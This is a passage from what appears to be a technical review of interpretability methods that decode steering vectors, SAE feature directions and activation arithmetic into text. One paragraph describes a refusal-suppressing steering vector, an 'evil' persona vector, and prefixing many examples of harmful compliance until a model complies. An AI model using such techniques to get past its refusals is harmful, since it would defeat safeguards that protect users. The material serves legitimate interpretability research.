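The first hidden unit always equals the input, but changing it does nothing to the output. The second is zero on every input, but raising it by 1 raises the output by 2. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two. Run the network on x = 1, and replace the part of the hidden state that lies along v with the corresponding part from a run on x = 5:

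(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The network now behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, so "the input value" describes v correctly by both natural association and causal effect. But the association comes from the first unit and the effect from the second. The third unit, which normally carries the signal, still equals 1.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Given that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, the model has to supply "Mary". They searched the feed-forward network of layer 8 for a direction that carries the order of the two names. Swapping activations along the best direction between sentences with opposite orders cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Swapping the feed-forward network's whole activation raised the preference by 8%, so the network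 as a whole hardly seems to carry this information. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the network's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction found by the same search in the residual stream cut the preference by 140.7%, usually reversing it, and by 127.5% after the same removal. Most decoders read the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be less common.

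In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which objected to calling any of this an illusion. They applied the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the signal, and the unit lost 80% of its effect, so the test can reject a good direction. They also noted that the layer 8 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and took this to mean that Makelov and colleagues had not found any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model share this task, so a shift of nearly half the preference from one part is substantial.

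The first objection is sound, and Makelov and colleagues concede that a change of coordinates would swap the roles of the directions in the toy network. But the unedited network still never produces the state (3, 2, 1), because its hidden states always have the form (x, 0, x). Even a description that passes both tests may therefore be wrong about how the model normally works.

Random vectors are simpler. The only thing to describe about their origin is that a computer drew some numbers. Some passages must have the highest projections on a random vector, so a determined reader could probably find a theme by natural association in the top ten. Adding a long random vector can also change what the model does, but the change rarely justifies a specific label. If a verbalizer confidently names the same topic every time, that consistency reflects the decoder prior.

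Suppose a researcher multiplies the feature direction for "French text" by −1. By origin, the result is reversed French. By natural association, it is "not French", because the texts with the highest projections on it are those with no French in them. That description is accurate but almost uninformative, since it fits nearly all texts. The vector's effect depends on where the researcher adds it. In a French passage, it might make the model switch to English, and "English" would then be a fair description of what it does. An English passage has no French to remove, and only an experiment can show what happens there.

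The third hard case is a steering vector that reliably changes behaviour although no text produces the resulting state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered states are normally unreachable from text. A model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context has only finitely many possible prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A random shift from one of these points has probability zero of landing on another. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations isn't random, so it needs a further argument. For any two prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the natural activation on the other is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it equals zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues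 rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. An earlier result extends the conclusion from randomly initialised models to trained ones.

The theorem excludes only exact matches, and it would still hold if the steering vector were a billionth as long. It doesn't show whether the steered state is close to a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave that question mostly to future work, but their experiments give some idea. They used three small chat models and two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find one that reproduced the activation. It recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token on all the steered ones. When the researchers took the nearest token anyway, they mostly got the original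 prompt back, and running that prompt without steering gave ordinary answers.

Because this search considers only prompts of the same length, the researchers also placed up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the prompt. Adding examples eventually made the model comply, as the steering vector does, but moved its activations further from the steered ones.

Describing a steering vector as "less refusal" can be correct about both how the vector was made and what it does to the model. But it is false to describe the steered activation as the state of a model that has read a certain prompt, because no prompt produces that activation. Activation oracles train on questions about the source text, so they may well give this kind of false description.

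### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can skip the choice of standard and attack all descriptions of synthetic vectors at once:

1. A trained decoder's description is warranted only for vectors like those in its training set.
2. Synthetic vectors are not like those in its training set.
3. So the decoder's descriptions of synthetic vectors have no warrant.

In the second premise, the problem cannot be novelty alone, because every activation on new text is also new to the decoder. The premise holds fairly clearly for a raw steering vector and a decoder trained only on natural activations. It is weaker for an activation that a researcher has steered slightly, since the original activation makes up most of the sum, and it fails for decoders trained on the kind of synthetic vector in question.

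One reply to the first premise appeals to linear structure. If activations are sums of feature directions, a decoder that has met each feature in natural activations has already met all the parts of a steering vector. For a decoder that is itself linear, the reply is exactly right. If D(h) = Wh for some matrix W, then

D(h₁ − h₂) = Wh₁ − Wh₂ = D(h₁) − D(h₂)

and a decoder with small errors on natural activations also has fairly small errors on their differences. But the argument requires the decoder to be linear as well as the model's representations, and the decoders in question are not. One threshold per feature was enough to make an SAE misread the corrigibility vector, and a verbalizer has dozens of non-linear layers. It may have learned to treat features separately, since that would help it on natural activations too. Nothing in its training guarantees this, though analogy tests, which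 decode sums and differences with known answers, can check it.

The model's representations are not entirely linear either. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies activations that encode which distribution a series of numbers comes from, using distributions with means between 300 and 700. These activations lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line from one mean towards another pushed the model's predictions far from any distribution of the right shape, while steering along the curve kept them much closer. Although the straight-line vector is a correct difference between two natural averages, "a higher mean" only roughly describes what it does.

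### How models respond to synthetic activations

If meaningful parts are enough to make the whole vector meaningful, a model should treat a vector built from feature directions much as it treats a natural activation. Researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small in 2024, starting with a July report by Heimersheim and Mendel, who gradually changed an activation in an early layer and measured how far the final layer's activation moved. They found plateaus around natural activations, regions where small changes make little difference to the output. Beyond the plateau, the output changes abruptly.

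Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, used this behaviour to compare real and synthetic activations. They took the activation at the last token of a ten-token prompt, before most of the model's layers had processed it, and moved it towards a target in up to 100 steps of length 0.5. For comparison, natural activations there have a norm of about 56. They then recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. There were four main kinds of target:

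| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 41.1 |
| Features matched for frequency and for their angles to the strongest feature | 43.5 |
| Features matched for frequency only | 49.6 |
| Random vector with the natural mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The random targets have the same mean and covariance as natural activations, so they are typical by Mahalanobis distance, but the model is less sensitive to movement towards them than towards real activations. Its sensitivity to movement towards vectors assembled from features is in between, and choosing features with realistic angles brings it close to the level for real activations.

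Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that an activation is more than a "bag" of features. This comparison supports that conclusion less than it first appears to, because the targets were at different distances. When each step instead covered 1% of the way to the target, the natural activations averaged 51.7, features picked at random 55.3, the matched features 55.7 and the random vectors 64.9. On this measure, carefully matching features did no better than picking them at random.

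A second experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers moved from each kind of vector towards a random one and counted the steps until the final layer had changed by a fixed amount. Natural activations had the flattest plateaus, the initial stretches where the final layer changes little. The carefully matched synthetic vectors had plateaus about as flat as those of random vectors, and the ones matched only for frequency had the least flat ones. So a vector can consist entirely of genuine features and still lack a property that natural activations have. This counts against the reply from linear structure, though the evidence comes from one early layer of one small model.

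Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that these regions become more sharply defined with more training and in larger models. Similar prompts tend to fall in the same region and lead to similar predictions. The plateaus are therefore probably not specific to GPT-2.

Later work on steering mostly assumes that models handle unnatural activations badly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among its hypotheses for why steering often fails. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds it into a mathematical model by assuming that a validity factor between 0 and 1 shrinks as the steering gets stronger.

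Plateaus also complicate the causal standard, because a short vector may leave the activation on its plateau and change almost nothing, while a vector three times as long in the same direction changes the output completely. A verbalizer that rescales its input to a fixed length cannot distinguish the two, so at best it describes the direction's effect at some unstated strength.

### The reply from causal effect

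A researcher can also gain reason to trust a description after the decoder has written it, by adding the vector to the model and checking that behaviour changes as the description predicts. This test doesn't depend on how the decoder was trained, so the word "only" makes the sceptic's first premise false. But this reply concedes a good deal to the sceptic, because the justification comes from the test, and the description is a hypothesis until someone runs it. If a decoder's descriptions of one kind of vector kept passing, that record would be some reason to trust the next one.

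The sceptic can answer that the test itself may mislead, because an unnatural activation may produce the predicted behaviour by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues give a small worked example, a circuit that sorts activations with four entries into class A or class B. One of its hidden units computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and passes on only positive values. For every natural activation in the example the sum is zero or negative, so the unit stays silent. The difference between the two class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives

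(0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5

The silent unit is now active, and it alone makes the circuit answer A. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), also makes the circuit answer A, but through a unit that natural class A activations use.

"Class A" is a correct description of this vector by origin, by natural association and by effect. Whether it also describes how the circuit recognises class A depends on the activation we add the vector to. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on which claim is being made. "This vector makes the circuit answer A" is true in both cases, but "the circuit normally reaches A this way" is false in the first. They also extend the example so that the unnatural activation gives the expected answer in one context and an unexpected third answer in another. A test in a single context would miss this difference.

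Luo and colleagues partly address this problem by passing a steered activation through their diffusion model, which moves it back towards the natural manifold and is meant to preserve its content. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, steering with SAE feature directions expressed a concept more strongly at the same fluency when this correction was applied. An effect that remains after the correction probably doesn't depend on leaving the manifold.

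Small parts of a vector can also affect behaviour. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which a slight change to a steering vector alters behaviour most abruptly. Removing these directions left a vector with a cosine above 0.974 to the original, so the removed part was at most about 23% of the original's length. In every condition they tested, steering along the removed directions alone reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases. A short description of the whole vector would almost certainly leave this part out.

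### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test in the opposite order, starting from a description and making the vector from it. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Unsteered, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

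The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They gave both versions to the reconstructor and subtracted one output from the other:

Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

AR stands for the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation h at the line break only, scaled to a fraction α of that activation's norm:

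h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter more at another layer, or that reconstruction may not fully preserve it.

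The test has an obvious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. The word "mouse" is in the edited text, so the vector may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse", regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edited words did not name the new answer, so repeating them can't explain the change.

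Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures what the model believes about its situation. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the activation affects the choice, but it could be either a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. The experiment establishes only the weaker reading, but that is enough for the causal standard, which concerns what the vector does.

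### Steering a model's reasoning with edited descriptions

*VERS* applies the same method to reasoning models, which often interrupt a solution with "Wait" and recheck their work. It uses an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B, whose descriptions usually end with a prediction of the text to come. The "continue edit" changes this prediction to an ordinary next step, and the "doubt edit" changes it to "Wait, let me double-check that." As in the rhyme test, the reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the difference between these vectors gives the steering vector.

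The first experiment added one such vector at one paragraph break, at a quarter of the activation's norm. It then measured how often the next paragraph opened with doubt:

| Vector added | Break before "Wait" | Break before an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Continue edit | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Doubt edit | 96.7% | 35.1% |

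Both edits shifted doubt in the intended direction where it had room to change. Before ordinary paragraphs, the random vector used as a control lowered doubt exactly as much as the continue edit did, so the small drop there is not evidence that the edit's meaning had an effect. The edit strength was kept low because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

The main experiment averaged the continue edits from 35 breaks in one solution into a single direction, N. Adding N at paragraph breaks, at full activation norm, shortened answers to the GSM8K school mathematics problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500 set, it shortened answers by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. On competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 7 points. Random vectors of the same norm did not shorten answers on the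 two sets where they were tried. "Continue without checking" is therefore a reasonable description of N by causal effect, but it is incomplete because N also suppresses some checks that the model needs.

The vector −N is a real example of a reversed direction. At a quarter of the activation's norm, it nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs per answer, from 28.7 to 53.2. The same 35 breaks also yielded a direction P, made with the doubt edit, but P did not reliably add doubt at any strength. P and N are almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.022. Which vector counts as the doubt vector therefore depends on whether we
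 judge by how the vectors were made, which picks P, or by their effect, which picks −N.

The failure of P is puzzling because single doubt edits had raised doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Perhaps the edit had little left to change, because the 35 breaks all came just before the model doubted anyway. The direction also depends on wording, since five paraphrases of the continue edit gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754. A phrase such as "more doubt" therefore doesn't determine a single vector, and a vector made from it can have different effects.

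The NLA in *VERS* reconstructs reasoning activations poorly, with an FVE of 0.30 against 0.63 on web text and chats, but N still works, so a low reconstruction score doesn't rule out a useful causal effect. However, *VERS* never tested whether the verbalizer was necessary, and hand-written sentences given to the reconstructor might produce much the same direction. The rhyme test has a similar gap. In both experiments, the verbalizer described only natural activations, and the reconstructor produced the synthetic vectors. The experiments are good evidence that text can specify a vector with a predictable effect, but neither tested whether a verbalizer given such a vector would write the matching text.

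## Descriptions of single feature directions

A feature direction by itself lacks both the shared component and the other features of a natural activation. An SAE doesn't output such a vector, because it adds the constant b_dec even when only one feature is active. The direction is also far from the activations that contain it. If an activation were the sum of 100 equally strong, orthogonal features, with no constant, each feature direction would have a cosine of only 1/√100 = 0.1 with the activation.

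Researchers want decoders to describe feature directions because labelling features from the passages that activate them most is slow, and each new SAE requires another run over a large body of text. A decoder that works from the direction itself would avoid both steps.

### Untrained models and the choice of scale

The first attempts used no training. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked the small open model Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X". They replaced the model's internal state at the position of "X" in an early layer with a feature direction multiplied by a chosen scale. They took the idea from two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, which put ordinary activations into a prompt in the same way.

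The explanations depended heavily on the scale. If it was too low, the model wrote explanations that contradicted one another, and if it was too high, it wrote generic ones about a word or phrase that refers to something specific. The best scale differed between features, so the researchers generated 32 explanations for each feature, at scales from 0 to 200. They ranked these by combining the cosine between the feature direction and a later state of the model with how certain the model was of its first word. According to a Llama 70B judge, the explanations matched the existing label for about 51% of features, or 54% when the judge was given only the three highest-ranked explanations.

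The researchers then checked 100 of the mismatches by hand. By a lenient standard, only the model's explanation was right in 33 cases and only the label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The labels were a weak basis for comparison because GPT-3.5 had written each one from a few passages. But some explanations failed for a reason unrelated to the labels. For a feature active on words that begin with "Char", the model described the meanings of some of these words (giving, as in charity, and things that are charming) instead of their shared spelling.

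A wrong explanation is usually as fluent as a right one. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives a hand-picked example from Llama-3.1-8B, a feature that is active on code that handles events such as mouse clicks. The untrained model described the feature as a small hill at a scale of 1, a device that detects an event at 2, and a formal meeting at 3. Only the second description is close to correct. With a small adapter trained on other labelled features, the same model described this one correctly at all three scales.

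### Training on labelled directions

In August 2026, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, reported the most detailed test of a verbalizer trained only on feature directions. Its prompt announces an intervention in the model's hidden states and ends with "The target concept is:". At a chosen layer, the program changes the state h at each of the last four prompt tokens to

h′ = h + α n̄ · v/‖v‖

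where v is the feature direction, n̄ is the average norm of the states at those four tokens, and α sets the strength, normally 0.2. The layer is the one whose activations the SAE was trained on. Training leaves the layers up to that point unchanged and adjusts the later ones, so the direction enters at the stage of processing where it belongs.

This formula makes the input somewhat less unusual. The states at the prompt tokens are natural activations with their shared component in place, and adding a vector a fifth as long, at right angles to them, turns them by only about 11 degrees. The later layers therefore receive something closer to a lightly steered activation than to a lone direction. The SAE that misread the corrigibility vector received it without a natural activation.

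Meng and colleagues took their training data from Neuronpedia, a public website with labels for millions of features. They first inspected 200 randomly chosen features by hand. For 155 of them, the most activating passages shared no clear pattern. Only 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the full sample, had an accurate label. They therefore had a language model filter the labels. It kept a feature only if its passages shared a clear pattern and the label was specific and fitted at least seven in eight passages.

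The main verbalizer is a copy of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 that receives directions at layer 16. Meng and colleagues trained it on up to 48,000 feature-label pairs from a dictionary of about 262,000 features, then had a judge compare its descriptions of held-out features with their labels. They used three test sets: 1,000 features that met the same quality standard as the training data, 1,000 that met a stricter standard, and 200 that met the stricter standard and came from early in the dictionary, where the SAE's training concentrates the features that matter most for reconstruction.

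| Training pairs | Standard set | Strict set | Strict set, early features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The judge was lenient, accepting descriptions that were broader or narrower than the label or strongly associated with it. The untrained baseline was also weak, because the model had only one attempt at one strength. In a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried five strengths on the untrained model and kept the best result. Its descriptions scored 40.1 out of 100 for similarity to the labels, compared with 76.2 for the trained model. Training clearly helps, but by less than the rise from 1.6% to 52.3% suggests.

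A verbalizer could in principle do well by memorising its training features and repeating the label of the closest one. Li and colleagues tested that strategy and it scored 58.5, so the trained model has learned something more general about how directions relate to meanings. The steep rise in the table after only 1,500 pairs also supports this, since so few features can't cover much of the dictionary.

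Results were much worse in smaller models and later layers. With 12,000 pairs, agreement on the standard set fell from 48.1% at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model to 24.5% at layer 53. At layer 22 of the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 3.9%. The drop at later layers may occur because the model has fewer layers left to turn the direction into words, but each layer also has its own SAE with different features, which could contribute.

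The main verbalizer also worked on a smaller dictionary for the same layer, with about 65,000 features, that it had never trained on. Agreement was 64.4% on the standard set, 65.9% on the strict set and 56.5% on the early features. Two of these scores are higher than those on the original dictionary, probably because the smaller dictionary's features are easier to describe. Two SAEs trained on the same layer are also likely to learn many nearly identical directions, so some of these features may closely match features in the training set.

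A harder test used features from other models. Meng and colleagues used ordinary text to fit linear maps from the activations of smaller Gemma models to those of the large one, then passed the smaller models' feature directions through these maps. For the 1-billion-parameter model, agreement on the standard set was 18.2%, slightly above the 17.6% of a verbalizer trained for that model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 32.8%, below the native verbalizer's 37.6%. Although the maps were fitted only to natural activations, they transferred feature directions fairly well. The argument from linear structure predicts this for the maps, which are the only part of the system that is actually linear.

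### The strength of the inserted direction

Meng and colleagues also varied the strength α, training a separate verbalizer for each value. Agreement on the standard set was 18.9% at 0.01 and between 50% and 54% at every value they tried from 0.1 to 1.0. Almost any reasonable strength therefore works if training uses it too. The result doesn't show that a verbalizer trained at one strength would work at another, so training may not have removed the untrained method's sensitivity to strength.

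Pepper and colleagues did vary the strength for a fixed decoder. Their adapter leaves the language model untouched and changes only the vector that goes into its prompt:

f(v) = av + b

Training adjusts the number a and the constant vector b. An experiment to separate the two contributions used an adapter trained on labels written entirely in capitals and multiplied v by different strengths. At a strength of 0.5, every description was in capitals, compared with 80% at 2.1 and 1.4% at 5.5. A language model also wrote short texts from each description. The share of these texts that activated the feature was 12.6% at 0.5, peaked at 42.8% at 2.1, and fell to 24.6% at 5.5.

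At low strength, b dominates and the model writes a generic description in the style of the training labels. At high strength, v overwhelms b, and the model loses the learned format and eventually the meaning. For the event-handling feature, the model wrote about an assistant explaining a new concept at strength 0.5 and gave a correct description at 1.3 and 2.1, but at 5.5 it produced the prepositions "on" and "at".

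Even between these extremes, the strength affects how specific a description is. For one feature of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a strength of 0.5 produced the description "Technical code documentation and explanatory text", while 2.1 produced one about a particular kind of variable in the build tool CMake. The broad description was better for recognising which passages activate the feature, and the narrow one for writing new passages that do. Both may be fair descriptions of the same direction, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much of its breadth comes from the feature and how much from the strength.

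### Two features at once, and reversed features

The verbalizer of Meng and colleagues trained on one direction at a time, always with a positive sign. They tried two inputs outside that training. First they added two directions together, each at half the usual strength:

h′ = h + 0.1 n̄ · v₁/‖v₁‖ + 0.1 n̄ · v₂/‖v₂‖

Adding a feature for exhaustion to one for deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion". River names and overflowing gave "river overflow", and love and coffee gave "love of coffee". These results are encouraging because the verbalizer had never had to report two concepts at once. However, the sum of two vectors contains no information about how the concepts relate, so the sum for love and coffee is the same whether the text is about someone who loves coffee or a couple who fell in love over it. The "of" in "love of coffee" must come from the verbalizer's learned associations between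 concepts. Details can also disappear. Combining a feature for firmware updates and security with one for version numbers gave only "software version numbers".

The second experiment changed α to −α, which reverses the direction. No SAE feature ever has a negative weight, so a reversed feature is stranger than a lone one. Meng and colleagues show three pairs of features:

| Descriptions of the two features | Descriptions after reversal | Cosine between the features |
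|---|---|---|
| "lessons learned"; "lessons" | "lesson plan"; "lesson plan" | 0.090 |
| "recent events and time"; "recent events" | "dates and years"; "dates and years" | 0.178 |
| "accessing information or services"; "more information" | "to do"; "how to do something" | 0.002 |

They conclude that the verbalizer captures how meaning varies with a direction's sign. The examples show that it responds to the sign, and that features with similar descriptions change in similar ways. It's much less clear that the new descriptions are correct. Judged by natural association, the description of a reversed "lessons" feature should match the texts with the most negative projections on the feature, and there is no obvious reason why these would be about lesson plans. The verbalizer might write the same description if it detected the topic and the reversed sign merely disrupted its output. Looking up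 those texts would help show which explanation is right.

These are all selected cases, and Meng and colleagues give no success rate for either experiment, so the examples show what the verbalizer can do but not how often.

### What the labels can support

Neuronpedia's labels summarise the passages on which a feature is active. When a verbalizer's description agrees with a feature's label, that is evidence that the description fits the text where the feature naturally occurs. The labels don't cover what happens when someone adds the feature direction to the model, so agreement doesn't test whether the description captures the direction's causal effect.

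In an SAE, the encoder matrix W_enc and its thresholds determine when a feature is active, while the verbalizer receives the feature's direction from a column of W_dec. Training tends to align the encoder and decoder but doesn't force them to match, so the direction may not correspond to what activates the feature.

Disagreement with a label is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that their judge had scored at zero. They attributed only about 28 to errors by the trained model, about 43 to poor labels, and the rest to mistakes by the judge or features too rarely active to describe well. In one case, the label referred to computational terms, but the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", which the model described correctly. A model trained on thousands of noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels themselves, just as a line fitted to scattered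 points can be closer to the truth than most of the points.

This is a good reason to test descriptions against the feature's behaviour instead. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) builds such a test into training. Its model first learns from Neuronpedia labels, receiving each direction by the same formula as an activation oracle. It then writes six candidate descriptions of a new feature. Another language model writes four texts from each candidate, and each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. Further training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions than plausible ones that scored lower. The whole procedure runs twice.

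They evaluated the result on 300 held-out features per layer, using two main tests. In the activation test, a language model writes ten sentences from the description, and the score is the share that activate the feature to at least half its recorded maximum. In the effect test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, do the same with two random features, and ask a judge which of the three sets of text fits the description, so guessing would score 33.3%. The table compares the trained model with the default Neuronpedia labels on three of the six layers they studied.

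| Model and layer | Activation test: labels | Activation test: trained model | Effect test: labels | Effect test: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0% | 46.1% | 62.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9% | 58.4% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2% | 26.6% | 33.0% | 38.3% |

In the first two rows, descriptions based on association also identify the effect about twice as often as chance, so association is evidence of an effect but doesn't guarantee it. In the third row, the labels do no better than guessing, and with 300 features, the trained model's 38.3% is not clearly better than guessing either.

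The link between association and effect also weakens in a model's later layers. In Gemma-2-9B, scores on a simpler test of whether descriptions identify activating texts stayed above 80% between 70% and 90% of the way through the layers, while the effect score kept falling. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates per feature from two to ten, which put more pressure on activation, the activation score rose but the effect score fell. They suggest that the reward favours narrow descriptions that mention the exact trigger but lose the feature's broader meaning.

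One could train a decoder to predict a vector's effects directly. Li and colleagues did something similar with Qwen3-8B, using natural activations instead of feature directions. They replaced the model's activation at one token with the activation from a parallel sentence, such as one about Rome instead of Paris. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. It was exactly right 64.0% of the time, but a version trained without the inserted vector was right 59.9% of the time, so most of the success came from the text in the prompt. Without this comparison, a good score on predicting effects doesn't show that the decoder used the vector.

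### Decoders trained on one kind of vector and tested on another

Training a decoder on feature directions improves its descriptions of other feature directions. To test whether the training also helps with other kinds of vector, Pepper and colleagues used both SAE feature directions and topic vectors. They made each topic vector by recording Llama's activation on a request such as "Tell me about" followed by a topic, then subtracting the average over all topics. They scored feature descriptions by the share of texts written from a description that activate the feature, and topic descriptions by how often the description picks out the right topic from nearly 50,000.

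| Adapter | Trained on | Feature test | Topic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| Scale and constant | Features | 46.1% | 8.7% |
| Scale, constant and small matrix | Features | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| Scale and constant | Topics | 39.3% | 79.4% |
| Full matrix | Topics | 22.1% | 93.7% |

The simplest adapter transferred in both directions, but poorly from features to topics. The more flexible ones did worse than no training on the kind of vector they were not trained on. The full matrix was the best adapter for topic vectors and the worst for features. The geometry of the two sets probably explains part of this. About 200 dimensions account for over 90% of the variation among topic vectors, while feature directions spread over nearly all 4,096, so training a matrix on topics provides very little information about most of the space.

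Feature training also helped only to a limited extent with natural activations. Given a sentence such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the model has to infer "Plato" to reach "Athens". Descriptions sampled at many layers and tokens included the unstated name at least once for 56.4% of sentences without training, 66.4% with the feature-trained adapter and 91.0% with the topic-trained one. The feature-trained adapter often named only the current token, which is what many SAE features represent.

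Li and colleagues had more success generalizing from features to other vectors. They scored a description by how well it predicted a vector's projections on the activations of new text. Their feature-trained model reached a correlation of 0.32 on differences between pairs of activations, against 0.21 for the best of five untrained attempts, and 0.50 against 0.43 on whole activations. These gains are similar in size to the gain on held-out features, where the correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.45. Their test is easier than naming one topic out of 50,000, since a vague description can still predict projections to some extent.

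Transfer does happen, but how much depends on the decoder and the test, and in the worst cases it is negative. A high score on held-out features is good evidence that a decoder will also describe other features from the same or a similar dictionary well. A steering vector, however, combines many features in positive and negative amounts, so a verbalizer trained on single features needs to be tested separately on steering vectors before anyone relies on its descriptions of them.

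## Descriptions of activation differences, sums and altered activations

A steering vector is usually a difference between activations, so the closest test of a verbalizer is to give it differences and sums with known right answers. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

### Word arithmetic

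In older systems that gave each word a single vector, king − man + woman famously landed close to queen. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether an NLA's descriptions follow the same arithmetic. They took 573 word pairs from a standard collection, including capitals with their countries and verbs with their past tenses, and ran each word through the model in a short chat prompt. Then they combined the activations of two pairs of the same kind, for example

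v = h(Greece) − h(Athens) + h(Baghdad)

and checked whether the description of v mentioned Iraq. They did this for about 30,000 combinations, with four descriptions of each.

When the activations came from each word's own token, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target, depending on the model. Between 45% and 78% named the third word (Baghdad in the example) and 27% to 34% named the second (Greece), but hardly any named the subtracted word (Athens). A verbalizer that only listed the three words used to form v would have mentioned Athens about as often as Greece, so the subtraction did affect the descriptions.

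The verbalizer could still have reached the target by a shortcut. It might write "Baghdad" first and then move from that word to "Iraq", so the researchers looked separately at descriptions that named neither of the added words. Baghdad's activation might also suggest Iraq by itself, so they described that activation alone and kept only the analogies for which none of those descriptions contained the target.

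| Model | Target named, all descriptions | Descriptions naming neither added word | Analogies where the third word alone never gives the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8% | 90.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.5% | 94.4% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.5% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.7% | 95.1% | 82.0% |

The first control rules out drift, but the rise in that column is not very informative, because a short description that leaves out Baghdad and Greece has more room to mention Iraq. The second control is better but doesn't rule out every shortcut. A verbalizer that detected Baghdad and "some country" could infer Iraq from geographic facts it had already learned. This would be easy for the roughly 46% of combinations that pair capitals with countries. Describing h(Greece) + h(Baghdad) alone would show how much the subtraction contributes.

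Results were less consistent at later tokens. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the target appeared in 54% of descriptions for Qwen, 93% for Llama and 74% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's rate fell to 40% under the second control, so much of its success probably came from the third word. At the next token, which gives the speaker's role, the target appeared in at most 2% of descriptions for any model.

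There is a more basic reason not to read too much into the analogies. Write each activation as the shared component m plus a specific part s, and number the words in the order Athens, Greece, Baghdad:

(m + s₂) − (m + s₁) + (m + s₃) = m + (s₂ − s₁ + s₃)

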